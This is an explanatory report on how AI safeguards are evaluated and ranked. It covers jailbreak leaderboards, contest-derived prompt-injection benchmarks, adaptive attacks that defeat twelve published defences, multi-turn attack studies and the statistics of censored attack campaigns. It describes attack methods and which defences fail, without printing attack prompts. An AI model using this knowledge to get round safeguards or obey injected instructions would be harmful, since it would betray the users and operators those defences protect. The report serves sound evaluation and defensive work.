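|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every field |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 in every field |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, except biology (over $14,200) |
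| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, except biology (over $14,200) |

These standings date from the week of 13 July 2026, although the researchers tested Gemini two weeks earlier. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol share first place. The random draws clearly separate Gemini from Grok. Roughly 1% to 3% of the attacks in the catalogue work against Gemini, and 5% to 8% work against Grok (95% intervals). The ranking leaves out open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said in the podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* on The Cognitive Revolution that his team has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

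#### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 and $278 are the money spent on random search against each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini.

Since a real attacker would stop at the first jailbreak, Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who tries random combinations until one proves reliable. The attacker tests each combination on eight requests, then tests the promising ones on 95 more. The total of 103 requests is enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with conventional error rates. If *s* is the average chance of passing the eight-request test, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 95*s* attempts per combination. The modelled cost is that average, times the price of an attempt, times the expected number of combinations tried before one succeeds. The model raises the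 cost if the successful attacks are near-duplicates.

The two methods can give considerably different results. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a cost of $24 for cyber attacks on Grok 4.5 and calls cyber Grok's weakest field. The cost model's estimate for the same field is $206, the most expensive of the four in which Grok broke. The ranking of the AI systems is much more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the cost model's assumptions one at a time, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

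FAR.AI's headline claim of a more than hundredfold gap compares a simple average of $58 with a modelled lower bound of $14,200. When both costs are modelled, the gap between Grok and the two leaders is at least 70-fold to 140-fold, depending on the field. The lower bound is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology on Grok, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any one model. The results also contradict the announcement's claim that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked in every field. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, and most of the universal jailbreaks from random search worked in only one field.

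#### How far to trust the order

The judge was a small OpenAI model that ran three automated checks: whether the reply complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. Measured against human labels on 600 replies, the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the real breaks.

So many misses make the three-quarters rule much stricter. With these error rates, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the breaks, so even an attack that worked on every request would score only 67% on average and would usually fall short of the threshold. This may partly explain why Grok 4.5 and Gemini have no universal jailbreaks in biology, but it can't be the only reason. The older Grok 4.3 had ten under the same rule, and the judge may miss fewer breaks when an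 attack works well. Gleave's explanation is that developers started with biology, where harmful requests are also easier to tell from legitimate ones.

Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models. The judge's miss rates were similar for Gemini (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). But the 200 labelled replies from Claude and GPT models contained no real breaks, so the miss rate for those models is unknown. Those replies also came from predecessors of the two models that share first place. Still, only a very large difference in miss rates could hide hundreds of universal jailbreaks.

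FAR.AI's announcement describes the test conditions as identical, which is nearly true. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the first stage with reasoning set to medium, while the others ran it with reasoning set to high. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to break, so this worked against the two leaders. The limit on reply length also varied, from 8,192 tokens (word fragments) for Gemini to 128,000 for the leaders, but fewer than 0.1% of replies seemed to be cut off under the lower limit. These differences probably didn't change the ranking.

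#### The Minimal Standard

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. The leaderboard's pass mark, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, is deliberately low. A model fails if any known or easily discovered combination of the catalogued techniques reliably gets it to give usable help in the five fields.

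The argument for this bar is that some developers already block these attacks with defences they have described publicly, so a developer whose model fails could have used them too. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail this test. Passing shows much less than failing does, because the Standard doesn't cover other fields or attacks outside the catalogue.

### Replaying attacks from a contest

Researchers can also build a list from attacks that people have used successfully. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) did this with a public contest in which red-teamers attacked agents built on 22 models. The resulting Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark is a fixed list of 4,700 attacks that try to elicit 44 forbidden behaviours, such as disclosing another patient's medical record.

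The researchers filtered the winning attacks with a stricter automated judge, then sampled up to five for each combination of behaviour and model. The maximum was 44 × 22 × 5 = 4,840, so nearly every combination must have supplied all five. They replayed the list on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. With one attack per behaviour, the attacks succeeded on between 20% and 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, the rate was close to 100% for most models. The list could therefore rank these models on one attempt, but with ten or more it mostly showed that all of them were weak.

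The researchers knew which model each attack was found on, so they could measure transfer, which is how often an attack found on one system also works on another. Their results form a grid with the source models as rows and the target models as columns. The speaker in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, puts the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model.

In the grid, attacks that had beaten the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, as CAISI later found in its contest. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, shared weaknesses. Attacks from almost any source worked on the weakest models.

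### When a ranked system supplied the attacks

The highest success rates in the grid are on the diagonal, where each attack is tried on the model it came from. This is expected, since each attack was listed because it beat that model, but it biases the ranking if that model is included.

Suppose testers build a list for the library, half from attacks that broke Alder and half from attacks that broke Birch, and that the three assistants are equally weak. Each fails on 80% of the attacks found by testing it and 30% of those found by testing another assistant. Alder and Birch will each fail on 55% of the list, because half of it comes from each one's own failures. Cedar will fail on 30% and rank first, only because nobody used it to build the list.

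The bias is smaller when the attacks come from more models. In ART, each contest model supplied about one attack in 22. With the same invented transfer rates, attacks would succeed about 32% of the time against a contest model and 30% against an unrelated newcomer. The bias grows again when models share weaknesses. If one developer had five models in the contest, and attacks that worked on one worked on the others 60% of the time, the success rate against each would be about 38%. A developer with many models in the contest can therefore look worse than one with none.

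One remedy is to score each model without the attacks that were found on it or its relatives, but then the models are no longer tested against the same list. Attacks found on robust models tend to be the strongest, so this would remove some of the hardest attacks from the most robust model's test and leave them in other models' tests. The safest option is to publish scores with and without these exclusions and treat the order as settled only where both sets of scores agree on it.

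Testers can also write attacks without targeting any of the models being ranked. Scale AI, a data company, tried this for a leaderboard described in its *Adversarial Robustness*. Ten full-time red-teamers wrote 1,000 prompts, 91.5% of them without targeting a particular model. They practised on three models outside the ranking, and a colleague who had seen no model replies chose the final prompts.

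Even this did not fully remove the problem. The red-teamers had trained mainly on three models, two of which, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were on the leaderboard in some version. Scale AI acknowledged that this could bias the results in either direction. The testers might know those models' weaknesses, or the developers might have trained the models on the testers' earlier attacks.

### How frozen tests age

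A developer who has seen an attack can train a model to refuse it or add a filter that catches it. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the published prompts they used because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known ones. Once a list of attacks is public, a low success rate may mean that a system resists attacks in general, or only that its developer prepared it for the ones on the list. A system trained on the list can rank above one that wasn't, even if new attacks break both equally easily.

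Responsible disclosure speeds this up. Before publication, Timm and colleagues gave developers an unredacted version of their report so that they could fix the weaknesses. This was clearly right, but the next models will be tested against attacks their developers have already seen.

As systems improve, their scores bunch near zero and the order loses its meaning. Scale AI's final standings show the effect:

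| Model | Serious violations in 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 ± 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 ± 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 13 ± 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14 ± 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16 ± 10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 20 ± 11 |
| Mistral Large | 37 ± 14 |
| GPT-4o | 67 ± 17 |

The test still distinguished GPT-4o from the leaders, but the top six models' margins of error overlap heavily. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025.

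Newer rankings have the same difficulty. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), the company that hosted the contest behind ART, launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, indirect prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, and an open model from Nvidia 94.3%. The 0.2-point difference between the two Google models probably isn't meaningful, though their lead over Nvidia's model plainly is.

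Tests of what AI systems can do go out of date in a similar way. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that AI systems now reach the top scores within months on evaluations meant to stay hard for years. The systems in a ranking also go out of date. By December 2026, Gray Swan's tracker covered newer models from all four developers on FAR.AI's July leaderboard.

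### Secret lists and new editions

A test stays useful for longer if its attacks are kept secret. ART's makers planned a private leaderboard for this reason, and Scale AI's later test, *Fortress*, publishes 500 of its just over 1,000 adversarial prompts and uses private ones to prevent contamination. But outsiders can't check prompts they can't see. Chouldechova and colleagues found harmless requests in a supposedly harmful set only because they could read it. Testing a hosted model also reveals the attacks to the company that runs it. A partly public list is a reasonable compromise. If a system does much better on the public part than on the private part, its developer may have trained on the public prompts.

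Organisers can also replace the attacks on a schedule. The security company CalypsoAI launched an index called CASI in February 2025 with a continuously updated attack library, according to Help Net Security's *CalypsoAI Security Leaderboard offers safety ranking of major GenAI models* (2025). Higher scores mean a more secure model. F5 Labs, the research arm of the security vendor F5, now publishes the index every month.

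A refresh can make scores much less comparable across editions. F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July and 70.28 in August, when its successor scored 45.20. The August edition therefore rates the successor 25 points less secure than Grok 4.3, but comparing the successor's August score with Grok 4.3's July score would make the successor look 29 points more secure.

The attacks, the scoring or the hosted model might have changed between those editions, and readers can't tell which from the scores alone. In another case, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the score for the largest of three Qwen3.5 builds fell from 92.37 to 77.58 between editions. Qwen3.5 is an open-weight model whose published files stay the same after release, so most likely either the test became harder or F5 Labs ran the model differently.

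To keep editions comparable, organisers can run some old systems on the new list and some old attacks on the new systems. If an unchanged copy of Alder scores 3% on last year's list and 9% on this year's, the new list is harder, and a new system's 9% is no worse than Alder's old 3%. This works best with models whose files the organisers hold, because companies alter hosted models and eventually withdraw them. Without these repeated tests, readers should compare systems only within one edition.

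### Yesterday's attacks

A fixed-opponent test holds the attacker constant and is easy to repeat. It is also cheap. By FAR.AI's figures, a random search across five dangerous fields costs a few thousand dollars per model, so it is practical to test each new version.

Different sets of attacks can also produce similar rankings. Timm and colleagues compared their randomly chosen attacks with those chosen by experts, using Grok and Gemini in all five fields. The experts' attacks succeeded far more often, but the ten combinations of model and field came out in nearly the same order with both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). Both sets came from the same catalogue, however, so the comparison doesn't establish whether attacks from outside it would produce the same order.

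The main objection is that a fixed test measures resistance to past attacks, while real attackers try something else after a refusal. For example, the safety instruction in Ganguli and colleagues' study seemed to work only against fixed prompts. FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks, partly because searching against each live model would have cost too much.

If recycled public attacks break a system, someone who can adapt them will almost certainly break it too, so a very bad score is strong evidence of weakness. A very good score is much weaker evidence of resistance. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about hands-on testing, reports that testers broke every system they tried. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, but The Cognitive Revolution notes that a determined expert can break the two developers' models, though it takes weeks.

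## Raising the pressure until systems fail

Attackers with enough time break nearly every system, but some systems take far more work than others. An escalating-challenge design measures that work by raising the pressure until each system fails. A stored list of attacks might score both Alder and Birch at zero, even though a persistent attacker could break one in an afternoon and would need a month to break the other.

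### Ways to raise the pressure

Organisers can raise the pressure in several ways, and each needs a rule for what to hold constant and when to stop. If two kinds of pressure rise at once, nobody can tell which one broke the system.

| What rises | What stays the same | When the test stops |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Goal, attacker, access | At the first break or the cap on attempts |
| Length of the conversation | Goal, attacker, number of conversations | At the first break or the cap on messages |
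| Freedom to adapt | Goal, access, budget at each step | At the first break or when the most adaptive attacker has spent the budget |
| Skill of the attacker | Goal, access, time per attacker | At the first break or when the best attacker's time is up |
| Access to the system | Goal, attacker, budget at each step | At the first break or when the budget runs out at the fullest access |
| Level of difficulty | Order of the levels, budget and pass mark at each | At the first failed level or after the last one |

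Adding attempts is the simplest method, and it produces a curve instead of a single score. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark in November 2025. A single strong prompt injection got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

An extra attempt adds pressure only if it differs from the earlier ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes two automated tools attacking the same small model on 560 tasks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but both tended to reuse a few tricks in new wording. When the researchers retrained the model on each collection, the larger one gave weaker protection. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection on 19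 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The 40 tasks were known weak spots and the sample is small, though the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. Many similar attacks may therefore test a system less than a smaller number of varied ones.

In longer conversations, attackers can build on earlier replies. Organisers have to decide whether ten messages in one conversation count as one attempt or ten, because a cap of 50 attempts would allow 50 such conversations in the first case and only five in the second.

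Adaptive attackers range from a program that rewords a refused request to a team that designs its attacks around one filter. After CAISI's early experiments on hijacking agents, NIST concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive, because a system may be protected only against known attacks.

Organisers might raise the attacker's skill by giving a novice a day to break the system and then, if it holds, giving an expert a day. They need evidence that the expert is the stronger attacker, which rating models can provide by estimating skill from results.

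*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest level, attackers see only the system's replies. At the next, they also see numerical scores, such as the probability the model assigned to each word, and at the highest they can inspect the model's internals. Companies that rent out their models rarely allow the highest level, so organisers can't raise access equally for every commercial system.

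A test with levels of difficulty, like the library's, which goes from a plain request to an expert, combines several of these. Organisers can check that each level is harder than the last by running the higher levels even on assistants that have failed a lower one. If Birch fails the second level but withstands the third, the levels are in the wrong order for Birch.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

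Researchers often publish a defence with a very low attack success rate (ASR), measured with a fixed list of attacks or a generic attack program. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve such defences using attackers who could adapt to each one and had plenty of computing power. These attackers achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences, whereas most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

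| How the defence works | Defence | ASR of adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% for each |
| Adds instructions to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers; StruQ | 100% for each |
| Trains the model on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters what goes in or comes out | Protect AI Detector; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Over 90% for each |
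| Filters what goes in or comes out | PIGuard | 71% |
| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Relies on something the attacker doesn't know | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Almost nothing in the results of the fixed attacks had suggested this. On AgentDojo, a public set of tasks for agents, those attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, so false positives from an automated judge are unlikely to explain the difference.

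They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. The search missed weaknesses that people could find, and a ranking based on the search alone would have counted those cases as resistance. Because the participants' result is a combined one, it doesn't show that a typical participant would beat the search.

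Using the table as a ranking would be a mistake. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure where they could and picked whichever attack seemed most promising, and they warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable across defences. They gave the search program the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider might not see. They also set no tight limit on effort, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. With such strong attackers, most of the rates are close to 100%, so their order means little. To rank the systems, testers would need to limit the attackers' effort enough that some systems withstand the attacks.

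Adaptive attackers don't always do this well. The researchers who ran the experiment with the two tools also built a defence, PIPETTE. According to Help Net Security, off-the-shelf injections succeeded against it less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. Part of the increase may come from the harder tasks, and 10% is still far below the rates in the table. The researchers tested PIPETTE themselves, on small models, so a stronger outside team might do better.

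### Single messages and conversations

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from the network equipment and security company Cisco, compares two levels of pressure on 15 closed commercial models, whose developers keep the internals private. Each model faced 2,006 single-turn prompts, which allow the attacker one message. In the multi-turn test, attackers could adapt over a conversation, and they made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models. The table lists nine of the 15 models in order of multi-turn ASR.

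| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |

The two tests rank the models differently. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite is twelfth of the fifteen on single messages and first on conversations. Gemini 3 Pro does much better than Nova 2 Lite on single messages but is second to last on conversations, as its rate rises from about 18% on the first test to 73% on the second. The two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the fifteen models, and Conley and Chang recommend reviewing any such model before deploying it.

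Turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a request before it answers, matters as much as the choice of model. It roughly halved the multi-turn rate of Grok 4.1 Fast. If a ranking lists only "Grok 4.1 Fast", readers can't tell whether reasoning was on.

The rates of all three Nova models fell in the multi-turn test, which was supposed to apply more pressure. An attacker in a conversation can always open with the message that would have worked alone, so if the goals and opening messages were the same, a longer conversation shouldn't lower the share of goals reached. The two tests must differ in more than length. Conley and Chang list largely different categories of harmful request for each. The multi-turn score also counts each attack separately, with nearly five per conversation, rather than whether any attack in the conversation succeeded. The results are good evidence that the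 two tests rank models differently, but they don't isolate the effect of conversation.

First place is also uncertain. If the multi-turn attacks were spread evenly across models, each model faced about 466. Simple 95% intervals would then be about 5% to 10% for Nova 2 Lite and 8% to 14% for Claude Opus 4.5, which overlap. The true intervals are probably wider, because attacks in the same conversation are not independent. The six models left out of the table all have multi-turn rates between 12% and 16%, too close together to rank with confidence. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok without reasoning are clearly behind all of them.

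The mix of attacks could also change the ranking. Conley and Chang sorted the conversations into five kinds of strategy. Averaged over all models, each kind succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time, but within each kind, the success rates against the weakest and strongest models differed by about 80 to 90 percentage points.

Cisco has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells AI Defense, a product for protecting AI systems. It says the study is meant to inform products like this one. The study's conclusion that security has to come from layers outside the model is also an argument for buying such layers. Conley and Chang took the verdict on each attack from Cisco's existing data without judging the replies again, and they give no error rates for those verdicts.

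They tested models without the filters and instructions that a finished product may have, which can make a large difference. In Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 5 with a web browser, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model by itself and in none of 129 scenarios with extra safeguards on, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). Amy Chang, who co-wrote the Cisco study, accepts that such safeguards help but says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that they do not eliminate the risk.

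### Scoring by attempts

PRISM Eval, a company that tests language models, scores each model by the estimated number of attempts needed, on average, to get a harmful reply. The attempts come from its Behavior Elicitation Tool, an automated attacker that searches for jailbreaks against each model. In the company's 2025 results, the hardest model to break took more than 300 times as many attempts as the easiest. If the tool can break two models on every goal, both have a 100% success rate, but one may still take hundreds of times as many attempts. Newer models have since replaced those in the 2025 test, so the result is more useful for judging the measure than for judging current products.

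Gray Swan's tracker instead limits attempts to 15 and reports the chance that at least one of these indirect prompt injections succeeds. A buyer has to know whether the attacks are adapted to the model being tested to interpret a score such as Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3%.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* probably doesn't adapt its attacks to each model it tests. On the tracker's front page, the company says that its public contests "source the attacks we test with" and that it keeps the test items private. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the score as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. The Space Lab reports that a mid-2026 version of the benchmark had 1,130 attacks for 28 scenarios, which also suggests that the tracker uses a stored collection. Contest participants adapted these attacks to the models in the contests,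 but a model that joins the tracker later seems to face them unchanged. The tracker's score is therefore best read as an ASR at 15 for a fixed, secret list of attacks.

An attacker who learned from each refusal might well do better than 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon. Andy Zou of Gray Swan himself criticises benchmarks with non-adaptive attacks, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, for creating a false sense of security. Attacks collected from successful contestants are stronger than those in most fixed lists, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

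Even with stored attacks, allowing 15 attempts separates models better than allowing one, because differences between rates near zero are hard to detect. In the mid-2026 version, Claude Opus 5 was compromised 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 20.0% with 15.

The tracker's benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse include both single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks, but their headline figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% for chemical requests and 2.9% for biological ones. iAfrica reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so the headline figures understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

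Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full control of what it publishes, though it also does private evaluations for AI companies. It developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the tracker ranks, helped write a paper on a Gray Swan contest for indirect prompt injections (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

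### Campaigns that never break

Organisers have to end each campaign at some point, and those that haven't succeeded by then are hard to score. In an invented example, attackers run ten campaigns against each of two new systems, again called A and B, and stop each campaign after 100 attempts if it hasn't succeeded. Four campaigns break A, at attempts 5, 12, 40 and 90. Six break B, at attempts 60, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 95.

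| Measure | System A | System B | More resistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns broken within 100 attempts | 4 | 6 | A |
| Average attempts in the broken campaigns | 36.75 | 77.5 | B |
| All attempts divided by breaks | 187 | 144 | A |
| Campaigns broken within 50 attempts | 3 | 0 | B |

The average over broken campaigns leaves out six of A's campaigns and four of B's, the ones in which the systems did best. It can even fall when a system improves. If A had also withstood the campaign that broke it at attempt 90, its average would have fallen from 36.75 to 19.

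Statisticians call the unbroken campaigns *censored*. The attackers would have needed more than 100 attempts, but nobody knows how many more. The same thing happens in medical studies when some patients are still alive at the end. Dividing the total number of attempts by the number of breaks includes the censored campaigns. For A, the four broken campaigns took 147 attempts and the six others took 600, which gives 747 / 4, or about 187 attempts per break. For B, it is 865 / 6, or about 144.

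This calculation estimates the average number of attempts needed for a break, assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success however many came before it. B's results don't fit that assumption. None of the first 59 attempts in each of its ten campaigns, 590 in total, produced a break. If the risk were 1 in 144 throughout, the chance of such a run would be less than 2%. From attempt 60 onwards, there were six breaks in 275 attempts, or about 1 in 46. Perhaps the attackers need about 60 attempts to learn how B works. The figure of 144 therefore understates B's resistance before attempt 60 and overstates it afterwards.

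The risk per attempt can also fall as attempts accumulate. At a constant success rate of 4.7% per attempt, attackers would have broken Claude Opus 4.5 about 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% of the time within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. A likely reason is that some scenarios were much easier than others, so attackers broke those early and the harder ones remained.

A *survival curve* avoids the assumption by giving the share of campaigns still unbroken after each number of attempts.

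| Attempts | A unbroken | B unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | 70% | 100% |
| 75 | 70% | 70% |
| 80 | 70% | 60% |
| 100 | 60% | 40% |

The curves cross between about 75 and 80 attempts, with B doing better before that and A doing better after. An operator who blocks accounts after 50 attempts should prefer B, provided that attackers can't open new ones, while an operator who expects attackers to make 100 attempts should prefer A. With only ten campaigns each, the crossing could be due to chance, but publishing the curves at least shows readers that there may be one.

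If organisers want a single number, they can use the average length of a campaign up to the cap, with unbroken campaigns counted as 100. This comes to 74.7 attempts for A and 86.5 for B. The average favours B because it gives credit for holding out early, and a higher cap could reverse the ranking.

Campaigns sometimes end before the cap for reasons unrelated to the attack. Suppose two of A's campaigns had stopped unbroken at attempt 30 because the testers' accounts expired. The Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way to draw the curve, counts only the campaigns still running at each break. A's curve stands at 80% after the breaks at attempts 5 and 12, and six campaigns continue past attempt 30. When one of those six breaks at attempt 40, the curve drops by a sixth to 67%, and when one of the remaining five breaks at attempt 90, it drops by a fifth to 53%.

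The method works only if the campaigns that ended early were just as close to success as the others. Testers who give up when they are getting nowhere would make a system look weaker than it is. If the system suspends accounts that attack it, the suspension is part of the defence, so organisers should count the system as unbroken up to the cap rather than treat those campaigns as censored. Otherwise, they should let the attackers open new accounts if real attackers could.

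When no campaign succeeds, organisers can only give a bound. At a cap of 50, B would have survived 500 attempts. If the risk were constant, it would be below 0.6% per attempt with 95% confidence (approximately three divided by the number of attempts). A break would then take at least 167 attempts on average, and multiplying that by the price of an attempt gives a lower bound on the cost. FAR.AI's figure of over $14,200 for the models it couldn't break is also a lower bound.

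The bound would be wrong for B, because the risk starts to rise just after the test stopped. If the rate after attempt 60 continued, attackers would need about 105 attempts on average. This kind of bound is therefore safest when the attempts are random draws, as in FAR.AI's search, because attempt 500 uses no more information than the first. When attackers learn, it is safer to report only that the system survived ten campaigns of 50 attempts.

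The same curves can be drawn with money or hours in place of attempts. Measuring in hours suits human experts, who may spend a morning planning one message, but it favours systems that are slow to reply.

### Whether an adaptive test is the same test

An attacker who adapts sends different messages to Alder, Birch and Cedar, so one can fairly object that each assistant is tested differently. If the attacker has a lucky idea while working on Birch and never tries it on Alder, Birch will rank lower even though the idea might have worked on both.

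Those who favour adaptive tests reply that organisers should hold the budget and procedure constant but let the messages vary. A locksmith who gets an hour at each of three doors will use different tools on each, but the comparison is still fair. Trying the same key in all three would be more uniform but would show much less about how secure each door is.

Sending every system the same fixed list of messages also favours systems whose weaknesses the list happens to miss. *AILuminate* (2025), an MLCommons paper that describes PRISM Eval's work, reports that techniques that worked against one system were often less effective against others. An adaptive attacker can look for each system's weaknesses.

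The reply is right about what to hold constant, but doing so is hard. Organisers have to choose a unit for the budget and keep attackers from applying what they learn on one system to the next. Running several independent campaigns against each system makes the results depend less on which attackers happen to have a good idea.

The same attack program, run with the same budget, can still work better against some systems than others. The automated search in the study by Nasr and colleagues missed 31% of the cases that people broke. If such misses are concentrated on one system, that system will rank too high. The best available check is to run two or three different kinds of attacker and compare the rankings they produce.

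Organisers should also control how much attackers know about the defences. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human attackers how a system's defences work, since a defence that depends on secrecy may fail once attackers learn how it works. But if Alder's developer publishes its design and Birch's does not, Alder's attackers start with an advantage, and the ranking penalises openness. The two results for MELON suggest that this advantage can be large, since its ASR rose from 76% to 95% when the attacker knew the design. Organisers can require every developer to brief the attackers in equal detail, or run the test with and without the briefing and publish both rankings.

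## Running contests between attackers and systems

A small red team can miss a weakness because nobody on it has the right idea. A public contest brings in hundreds or thousands of attackers, so one person's blind spots matter less. CAISI values contests because real adversaries keep adapting their attacks, and it thinks human contestants give a better measure of how defences will hold up against them.

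Contest organisers give up much of the control that staff in a laboratory test have over who attacks which system and for how long. Entrants make most of these choices themselves and attack the systems where they expect to win, so the contest's rules affect the ranking.

Gray Swan has run two of the largest contests. The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which supplied the attacks for the ART benchmark, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the 13-model contest that CAISI describes, ran for three weeks in late 2025.

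### Who attacks which system

Anyone could register for Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which offered $171,800 in prizes. Under the rules, $5,000 of this went to newcomers, at $100 each for the first 50 to score a break. The ten best attackers could also get fast-tracked job interviews. Beginners add variety, but many start with well-known tricks, so a contest with mostly beginners favours systems trained against those tricks.

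Organisers hide the names of the systems because a system's reputation affects how much effort entrants put into attacking it. If entrants knew which agent ran on Claude, some would avoid it as too hard and others would attack it for the prestige. The Challenge gave its models code names such as Polaris and Capella, and entrants who tried to identify them risked disqualification. Code names can still acquire reputations if entrants tell each other which systems are easy.

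*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Arena showed each entrant the models under a different random set of names, listed alphabetically. The site preselected the first name, so people who never changed the default were spread roughly evenly over the models.

Entrants in the Arena could switch freely between models and goals. This lets them pursue a promising weakness, but it can also reverse the ranking. In this invented example, Birch is twice as easy to break as Alder for beginners and experts alike:

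| System | Beginners' ASR | Experts' ASR | Share of attempts by experts | Overall ASR (share of attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1% | 5% | 80% | 4.2% |
| Birch | 2% | 10% | 20% | 3.6% |

Birch ranks first only because the experts preferred to attack Alder. Random assignment prevents this, but attackers assigned a system they find dull may give up. As a compromise, organisers can ask every entrant to make a fixed number of attempts on each system before choosing freely, and rank the systems by those assigned attempts alone. They can also correct for attackers' skill when they compute the ranking, if enough people attacked several systems.

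### Goals, judges and appeals

The Challenge released its 44 goals in four weekly waves. New goals gave latecomers a chance at the prizes and kept the early leaders busy.

ASRs are harder to compare when a system misses some waves. GPT-5.1 joined the Arena at the start of the second main wave, so its ASR covers only that wave's goals. If those goals were harder for attackers than the earlier ones, GPT-5.1 looks more resistant than it is. The fairest comparison would use only attempts from that wave for every model.

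Some systems also can't be tested on every goal. Three models in the Arena could not process images, so they faced only 29 of the 37 goals, missing the eight that involved operating a computer through screenshots. Gemini 2.5 Pro had its highest ASR on those eight goals, at 16.2%, compared with 8.9% on goals that involved calling software tools. It would still have ranked last without them, but by a much smaller margin.

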